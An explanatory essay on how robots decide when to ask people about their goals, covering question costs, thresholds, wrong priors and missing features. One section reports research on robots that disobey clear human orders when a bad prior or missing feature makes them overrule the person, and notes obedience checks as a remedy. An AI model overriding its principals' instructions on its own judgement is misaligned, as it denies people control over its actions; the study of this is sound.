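If a robot can ask only a limited number of questions, asking now leaves it one fewer for later. For example, it may have one question left and two decisions to make. Asking now would raise its chance of success by 0.2. At the second decision, asking is equally likely to raise it by 0.5 or 0.1, an average of 0.3, so the robot should save the question. If the second decision is the last of the day, the robot should then ask even for a gain of 0.1. It has good reason to ask on the first morning if the answer will stay useful. Learning where someone keeps their medicine, for instance, might be worth 0.2 a day for years.

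He and colleagues train one version of the robot with a reward for each decision, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Acting unaided would be wrong | Acting unaided would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| Act | −1 | 1 |

With these scores, if e is the probability that acting unaided would be wrong, the robot averages 1 − 2e by acting and e − c by asking. Asking is therefore better only if e is greater than (1 + c)/3. Even if c were zero, the robot would need more than a one-in-three chance of a mistake before it asked, because an unnecessary question forfeits the full point awarded for correct help, even though the person still gets that help after answering.

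In another version, based on expected loss, the robot asks when e × (penalty for a mistake) is greater than the penalty for a question. The threshold for e is then the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. With c = 0.2, the reward table gives a threshold of 40%. A mistake in that table lowers the score by 2, ten times the penalty for a question, so the expected-loss rule would use a threshold of 10%. Builders who write a reward table should work out the threshold it implies, because reasonable-looking numbers can still produce a robot that rarely asks.

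He and colleagues tested the system in five simulated homes with ten simulated people. Versions that could ask questions generally did better than versions that couldn't, especially on tasks where the robot saw only a video of what the person was doing. The two trained versions often asked a lot at first and less as they built up a history. A version prompted with two examples asked most often and was highly accurate. Others asked so rarely that they left important uncertainties unresolved. The simulated person always replied with the true intention or task, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would cope with vague or mistaken answers.

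To compare versions, He and colleagues divide the accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks one question every two steps and reaches 80%, it scores only 0.53, and it would need 90% to get back to 0.60. An extra question improves the score only if it adds more correct actions than the current score, so each question has to help more as the score rises. The measure is a convenient summary, but it weights all questions equally and all mistakes equally, which makes it a poor guide for a robot that handles both tea and medicine.

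### When to stop asking

Many robots stop asking when their belief in one intention passes a fixed threshold. If answers are right 90% of the time, a robot needs one favourable answer to raise its belief to 98% from a prior of 0.9, and three from a prior of 0.1.

The right confidence threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with asking another question. If one more question would settle the matter, the robot should ask as long as the chance of a mistake times its penalty exceeds the penalty for asking. It should therefore stop asking when its confidence reaches 1 − (penalty for a question) / (penalty for a mistake). If a mistake is five times as bad as a question, the threshold is 80%. The ball-moving robot's 98% would suit a mistake fifty times as bad as a question, which seems excessive for a misplaced ball.

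When answers are unreliable, a robot that considers only the next question can stop asking too soon. In the example of the papers, suppose the robot starts at p = 0.6, each answer is right 90% of the time, mistakes are independent, and each question subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. The first question is worth asking. After a yes, the belief is 0.931 and acting is worth 7.93. One more question followed by a decision would raise this to 8.24, a gain of 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 subtracted for asking, so the robot stops asking. After a no, the belief is 0.143. A yes to the next question would only bring it back to 0.6, where the robot would still do nothing, so the robot gives that question no value and stops asking in this case too.

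The robot should ask again whether the first answer is yes or no. If it gets a yes and then a no, it is back at 0.6, where another question is worth 4.1 after its cost. Counting that possibility raises the value of a second question after a yes to 8.38, compared with 7.93 for acting immediately. After a no, two further yeses would make it worth throwing the papers away. That is unlikely, but the chance of it makes continuing worth 0.38 after all costs.

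### Using actions as questions

Asking aloud isn't always practical, because the person may be in another conversation or unable to speak. A robot can instead act so that the person's next move reveals their goal. The method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for moments when this works well, called *critical decision points*. It adds up how differently people would act next, over all pairs of goals:

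M(state) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the set of probabilities for the next action of a person with goal i, and D is the distance between two such sets. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to be making oatmeal or a parfait. Both need oats, but only the oatmeal needs salt and only the parfait needs sugar. While the oats are still on the shelf, the person will fetch them next with probability 0.8, whichever dish they are making, and will otherwise fetch the salt or the sugar. The distance between the next-move probabilities for the two dishes is 0.2 on a common measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and seeing the next move gives the robot an expected 0.2 bits of information. If the robot fetches the oats itself, the person has to go for the salt or the sugar, so the distance rises to 1 and the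 next move gives a full bit. The robot then learns as much as it would from a perfect yes-or-no question, and it has also fetched an ingredient the person needs.

The cooking robot in the paper looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move. It gives each sequence one score for how many recipes the actions would suit and a second for how its current belief compares with the one it would have afterwards. Unlike M, the second score depends on the robot's current belief.

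In the experiment, the robot and a simulated person took turns to make each of 30 recipes, with three trials and equal starting probabilities. The recipes take 18.7 steps on average if nobody wastes a move. The experiment compared the new method with a robot that planned for information gain, a version of the method that ignored earlier actions, and Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal from the person's actions without trying to reveal it.

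| Robot | Average extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The new method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the meal and its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than the other methods. In a trial on a real robot arm, with a researcher making a smoothie, it wasted one step, compared with seven for the information-gain robot, including fetching an onion. In a second trial, with a parfait, the new method wasted three steps and the information-gain robot wasted eight.

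These results don't show that information gain is a bad way to choose actions, because the two robots also behaved differently while they were unsure. The new one preferred actions that suited many recipes, while the information-gain robot was rewarded for actions that suited the most likely one. When the researchers kept only the preference for widely useful actions, the new robot predicted the recipe well but wasted steps; with only the comparison of beliefs, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly. Much of the new robot's success in predicting the recipe therefore seems to come from its preference for widely useful actions, probably because it does the steps that recipes share and leaves the distinctive ones to the person. A fairer test would give the information-gain robot the same preference.

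Both robots had to act on every turn, so an uncertain robot was bound to waste steps. If it had been able to wait, as in the off-switch game, it could have left the onion on the shelf. The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the robot needed 10,000 example sequences for each recipe to learn what people's actions implied.

The method can also work on people who don't want to reveal their goals. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a critical decision point. The robot then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In four simulated buildings, it caught the hider faster than robots that explored at random or just chased the hider. With real robots and a researcher steering the hider, it made the catch in 27 time steps on average, compared with 66 for random exploration and 51 for chasing.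 Neither alternative planned for information gain.

BALI's tests roughly compare steering people with talking to them. With a known list of recipes, an earlier method based on critical decision points made 2.12 mistakes per meal. BALI, which also heard the person's preferences, made 0.12 without asking questions when it had the same kind of example sequences, and none when it could ask. In a kitchen where people can talk, talking seems to prevent more mistakes than steering them through what the robot fetches. The size of the advantage is uncertain because both papers take the earlier method from the same 2024 work, yet it wasted 9.46 steps per meal in one and made 2.12 mistakes per meal in the other.

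## What happens when the prior is wrong

A robot decides whether to ask a question, and which one, using probabilities that may be wrong. The prior may give the true intention too little probability, as when the robot expects the person to want the blue cup but they want the glass one. The prior may also give the true intention zero probability, perhaps because a mistaken answer ruled it out earlier. Or the robot may be unable to represent the intention, as when a delivery robot measures only time and grass but the customer wants it to keep away from the neighbour's dog.

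If the prior gives a person's actual intention too low a probability, more answers from that person will correct it. But a probability of zero stays at zero until someone changes it. If a goal or feature is missing from the robot's model, someone has to add it before the robot can give it any probability.

### How many answers it takes to recover

If answers are again right 90% of the time, each yes to a question about the true goal multiplies that goal's odds by nine.

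| Prior on the true goal | After 1 yes | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.450 | 0.880 | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.422 | 0.868 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A goal with a prior probability of 0.1 passes one half after two yes answers. A goal that starts at 0.001 needs only four, although its prior is a hundred times lower. When people answer reliably, a low prior therefore takes fairly few answers to correct. If answers are right only 70% of the time, each yes multiplies the odds by 2.33, and the two goals need three and nine answers.

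### Why the correcting answers may not arrive

The table's figures apply only if the robot asks about the person's true goal, but a robot that assigns that goal a low prior has little reason to ask about it. A question about a goal with a probability of 0.001 yields an expected 0.0025 bits of information, about 200 times less than a question about a goal with a probability of 0.5.

For example, suppose a person wants a tin mug. The robot gives the mug a probability of 0.001 and the blue, red and glass cups 0.7, 0.2 and 0.099. It can ask about one cup at a time, and it always picks the question with the highest expected information gain. It asks about the blue cup, then the red, then the glass, and correctly hears "no" each time. The probabilities are now 0.694 for the blue cup, 0.198 for the red, 0.098 for the glass and 0.009 for the tin mug. The three noes nearly cancel out because each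 counts against one cup and in favour of the other two. The robot asks about the same three cups twice more before it reaches the mug, in its tenth question instead of its fourth. The yes raises the mug's probability to 0.868.

If the mug starts at zero, the three noes return the robot to its starting probabilities, and it asks the same three questions again. It will repeat this forever, each time assuming that the person made a mistake. If the robot instead assumed perfect answers, the third no would leave every probability at zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, an error that someone would at least notice.

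Many robots would stop asking long before the tenth question, and MIGU asks at most one. If a robot acts once it is 80% confident, and its prior wrongly gives the blue cup a probability of 0.9, it fetches the blue cup without asking anything. If the person drinks from it anyway, the robot may even record this as evidence that they wanted the blue cup.

A missing feature is harder to spot, because the robot's questions look sensible. The delivery robot asks about time and grass, and the customer answers with the dog in mind. If the dog lives beside a lawn, the robot will conclude that the customer cares about grass. It will never ask the customer to compare two routes that differ only in how near they pass to the dog, because the routes are identical by its measurements and it would expect to learn nothing from the answer.

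### Ignoring a sensible order

A bad prior can also lead a robot to disobey a clear order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The human and the robot share a reward, a weighted sum of features, but only the human knows the weights. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. Unlike in the off-switch game, which concerns when a robot should consult a person, the person here always speaks first and the robot learns from the orders.

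If its models are correct, a robot that acts on its whole belief about what the human wants gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, and more if the human ever makes mistakes. It can get more only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues call the difference in reward the *autonomy advantage*, which becomes negative when the robot's model is bad enough.

The delivery robot shows how a prior can cause this. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that the customer wants the grass spared. Crossing the grass is worth 1 to a customer in a hurry and −1 to one who wants it spared, and the customer's orders match what they want 90% of the time. The customer says to cut across. The robot's belief that the customer is in a hurry rises from 0.05 to 0.32, but crossing still has an expected value of −0.36, so the robot goes around the grass. If the customer repeats the order the next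 day, the belief reaches 0.81 and the robot obeys.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its average weights, or on its single most probable set, may ignore a reasonable first order in this way, because there is always a possible prior that outweighs the order. A robot that uses the *maximum likelihood* estimate ignores the prior and picks the weights under which the order was most probable. It follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, provided the designer sets a suitably large limit on the length of the weight vector. It also acts the same whatever value of β it assumes, since a wrong β only scales its estimate.

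Some orders are not the single best choice under any weights. If three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, one of the outer two always beats or ties with the middle one. A person who prefers the middle one to both others must care about something besides these features, or have a preference that isn't a weighted sum of them.

Missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions but measures only one feature. Only the actions that score highest and lowest on that feature can ever look best to it, so it will refuse orders to take the other eight, however good the human's reasons are. An extra, irrelevant feature makes the robot more obedient, because it gives the robot another way to explain an order as the right choice.

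Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten actions per step and ten features that mattered. They drew the weights and features from standard bell curves and set the human's rationality to 0.5 in the formula used for the cups, which they write as β = 2 because they divide by β. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features followed most orders at first, then fewer as it learned, until it followed only the best ones. With extra features, it was more obedient and still reached the full autonomy advantage. With features missing, it was less obedient and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

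A maximum likelihood robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, so frequent disagreement with first orders suggests that its features are wrong. In the simulations, the robot obeyed ten orders unconditionally to test for this. It estimated the weights from each order alone, as if that order were the first, and checked whether it would have followed it. If the share of orders it would have followed was clearly below one, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

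The check works best when the robot is missing many features. Nine features are enough to make each of ten actions best under some weights, barring coincidences, so a robot missing one feature out of ten would pass the check. The advice to include too many features rather than too few still seems right, because an irrelevant feature makes the robot ask some extra questions, while a missing one can leave it confidently wrong.

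### When the robot chooses its own evidence

A robot that chooses its own questions also determines what data it learns from. If its model of the person is wrong, questions chosen to be informative can teach it less than random ones. Most of the research on this comes from experimental design and concerns a wrong model of how answers are generated rather than a wrong prior. None of the tests involved robots.

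Suppose a person wants a robot to stay at least a metre away and doesn't care beyond that, but the robot assumes that each extra metre is worth the same. The comparison it expects to be most informative is between extremes, such as touching distance and three metres. The person always picks three metres, and the robot concludes that further is better without limit. Random comparisons would have included two metres against three, which the person would have chosen between arbitrarily.

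Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured the effect in simulated choices between a gamble and nothing. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. When the simulated people followed it, a learner that chose questions by information gain learned faster than one that chose at random, and both predicted equally well by the end. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, choosing by information gain led to worse predictions across the full set of 200 gambles than choosing at random. The gap generally grew with the size of the mismatch.

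The damage was smaller when the learner assumed that answers were noisier. In a simpler test, where the learner fitted a straight line to a curve, raising the assumed noise tenfold removed the difference between chosen and random data. Sloman and colleagues then kept the original choice of data and changed only the noise assumption used for learning from it. The improvement was nearly the same, so almost all of it came from drawing weaker conclusions rather than from asking different questions. However, a robot this cautious needs more answers to correct a wrong prior. If it assumes that answers are 70% reliable, it needs nine in favor of a goal to raise that goal's probability from 0.001 to above 0.5, even if people are really right 90% of the time.

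Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, argue that when the model is wrong, good data should not only be informative but also resemble the situations in which the learner will later have to perform, and lead to learning errors that offset the model's. If the right speed at a corner is 10 and the model's best overall fit gives 8, a learned speed of 9 is off by 1 and a learned speed of 7 is off by 3, although both are equally far from the model's best fit.

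The method multiplies the information gain by a score for each requirement. The score for offsetting errors depends on the truth, so the method has to use a second trained model in place of the truth. When the model was wrong, the method had the lowest prediction error in all three tests: fitting a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. In the last two, its data was the least representative of any method's, so representativeness can't explain the whole benefit. A builder using the method would need a sample of the situations the robot will face, which a few ordinary days in the home could supply.

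Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game against an opponent who can distort both the prior and the answer model, up to a fixed budget. The best defence turns out to be a change to Bayes' rule:

P(intention | answer) ∝ P(intention) × P(answer | intention)^α

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values make each answer count for less. The learner also uses a more cautious version of information gain to choose its experiments. The tests used an incorrect model of the answers but a correct prior. In simulated A/B tests, which compare two versions of something, the typical error fell from 0.106 with the ordinary method to 0.071 with α near 0.1. In line fitting, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247.

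This remedy is risky when the prior is bad, because it discounts the answers and leaves the prior at full strength. With α = 0.5, a 90% reliable yes multiplies the odds by three instead of nine, so a goal with a prior probability of 0.001 needs seven such answers instead of four to become more likely than not. The builder also has to choose α in advance, without knowing how wrong the model is.

### Leaving room for something else

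The easiest way to protect against a zero prior is to reserve some probability for goals that aren't on the list, as the placeholder does in the method of Ma and colleagues. Suppose the robot reserves 0.05 for "something else" and scales the three cups down to 0.665, 0.19 and 0.095. The person wants the tin mug and answers no to blue, red, glass and then blue again. The probability of "something else" is now 0.556, and the robot can ask an open question. Without the reserve, it would have kept asking about the same three cups.

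When the person does want the blue cup, the reserve has little effect. One yes raises the probability of blue to 0.947 instead of 0.955. Predicting how someone with an unlisted goal will answer is harder. The robot can safely guess that they will say no to each listed cup, but they could answer yes or no to "is it for a hot drink?", and either answer gives little evidence about whether the list is complete. The robot also needs some way to understand the reply to its open question.

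Flattening the prior, for example by mixing in a little of the uniform prior, helps with goals that are on the list but given too little probability. With twenty goals and a mixture of 90% old prior and 10% uniform, a goal at 0.001 rises to 0.0059, and the robot needs three answers instead of four to find it. The robot will sometimes ask an extra question of people whose wishes the original prior had right. *Asking Smarter Questions* flattens the prior only over the features that the demonstrations taught badly, which adds fewer questions but depends on identifying those features correctly.

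### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

The robot that kept asking about three cups ignored a clue that its prior was wrong. In each round, the person said no to all three cups, so if they wanted any one of them, one of those answers had to be a mistake. If the robot had treated the person's accuracy as unknown, its best estimate of that accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 67%. When an attentive person seems to answer almost at random, whichever goal the robot assumes, they probably want something the robot hasn't considered.

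Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build this idea into a robot arm. The robot holds a joint belief over the weights and the rationality parameter β. If some set of weights explains what the person did, the belief settles on those weights with a high β. If none does, it spreads over all the weights at low values of β. They suggest that a robot working alongside someone should stop and ask for clarification when, for every set of weights w:

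most probable β given w < ε

The builder chooses the threshold ε. All the weight vectors must have the same length, because otherwise a longer one could make up for a lower β.

Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee down from a shelf. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants steered clear of the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was correctly low for every set of weights.

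Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the person was avoiding the laptop. The robot also had trouble with staying close to the table, a feature it did know. Its formula favoured dropping the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. Combining all 12 demonstrations revealed the right weights. The measure can therefore fail to detect that a feature is missing, and it can also wrongly suggest that a known feature is missing.

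When someone pushes the robot during a movement, the full calculation is too slow, so the robot checks how efficient the push was. It compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup ends up slightly lower, a much smaller push would have lowered it just as much, so the person probably wasn't trying to change its height.

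In another study, 12 people corrected the arm on four tasks. The corrections concerned the cup's angle or height, and the robot had a feature for the relevant one in half of them. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, because it didn't draw false conclusions from the push. When the feature was present, the two did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it significantly higher on understanding what they wanted, since it had only learned to leave its weights unchanged.

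A robot can't tell from low confidence which feature is missing, or whether the person was careless. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer set of hypotheses makes a missing feature harder to detect, since some hypothesis will fit almost any single action. The robot then needs more varied input to find that none of them fit.

### Questions that show what the robot believes

A person who can see what the robot believes may notice a mistake more easily than the robot can. But informative questions can hide the robot's beliefs. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't. Someone watching would think the robot was still confused about stacking.

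Their robot summarizes its belief as the average and spread of each feature across the movements it might choose. It assumes that people expect its questions to match: if both options stack the dishes, it must know about stacking, and if they differ in height, it must be unsure about height. It then picks the question with the highest total of

information gain + λ × (probability the person gives to the robot's actual belief)

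where λ sets how much weight to put on being understood. As the robot learns, there is less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly just show what it has concluded.

In an online study, 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, and they correctly identified which preferences it knew. In simulation, such questions taught the robot no faster than random ones, so Habibian and colleagues choose questions that are both revealing and informative to the robot. In an in-person study, ten people taught a Fetch arm three tasks. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing than purely informative ones, and saw no significant difference in what the robot finally learned.

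A follow-up with ten more people came closer to the problem of a wrong prior, because the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever the participants answered. After 12 informative questions, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned anything, but after 12 combined questions they correctly identified the cup as what it hadn't learned. In a second task without this restriction, the robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. People who saw the combined questions typically let it start work after about six, while those who saw informative questions answered all 12 and never trusted it.

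The blocked robot still varied the cup in its questions, so these results show that people can spot something a robot is failing to learn, but not that they would spot a feature it lacks. A robot that is certain and wrong might also show two movements that both stack the dishes in the wrong cupboard. The person would see the mistake but couldn't report it by choosing between them. Builders who use revealing questions should add an answer such as "neither", with room to explain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the robot states in ordinary language the preferences it has inferred.

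### Trying the first question under several priors

Before anyone uses the robot, its builder can check how much the first question depends on the prior. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, study a wrong prior and treat the answer model as correct. In their example, a doctor chooses between two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. If half of patients have the condition, both tests gain 0.31 bits. If 70% have it, A gains 0.310 and B 0.265, and if 30% have it, A gains 0.234 and B still gains 0.265. A doctor who isn't sure of the prior has reason to choose B, because its lowest gain across these priors is higher than A's. A robot has the same choice when one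 of its options is to offer a cup to a polite person who always accepts the right one but also accepts half of the wrong ones.

Go and Isaac generalize this by scoring each experiment on its lowest information gain under any prior close to the original. Approximating this score takes little extra computation because it reuses numbers from the ordinary calculation. But every prior it considers assigns zero probability to whatever the original ruled out, so the method helps only when the original gave the truth a probability that was too low but above zero.

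A rougher version needs only a few priors and a table. Suppose someone asks for "my jacket" and there are four: a blue raincoat, a grey wool coat, a black denim jacket and a blue cardigan. Past records give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A language model prefers the wool coat and gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A third prior treats all four equally. With 90% reliable answers, the gains in bits are:

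| First question | Records | Language model | Equal | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The raincoat?" | 0.512 | 0.358 | 0.412 | 0.358 |
| "The wool coat?" | 0.358 | 0.512 | 0.412 | 0.358 |
| "One of the two coats?" | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.531 | 0.358 |
| "A blue one?" | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.531 | 0.456 |

"A blue one?" is the safest choice because it never gains more than 0.056 bits less than the best question, whereas asking about the raincoat could gain 0.154 bits less. This largest possible shortfall is often a better guide than the lowest gain. If one of the priors put nearly all its probability on one intention, every question would gain little under it, and the lowest gain would reflect that prior alone.

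The builder should also check whether the robot would ask at all. If a mistake is only twice as bad as a question, the robot acts without asking once it is 50% confident. It would then fetch the raincoat if its prior came from the records, and the wool coat if it came from the language model. When plausible priors lead to different actions, the robot should ask.

All three priors cover the same four jackets, so the table can't show that a jacket is missing. To test for this, the builder can simulate a person who wants a jacket that isn't on the list and count the questions until the robot asks an open-ended one.
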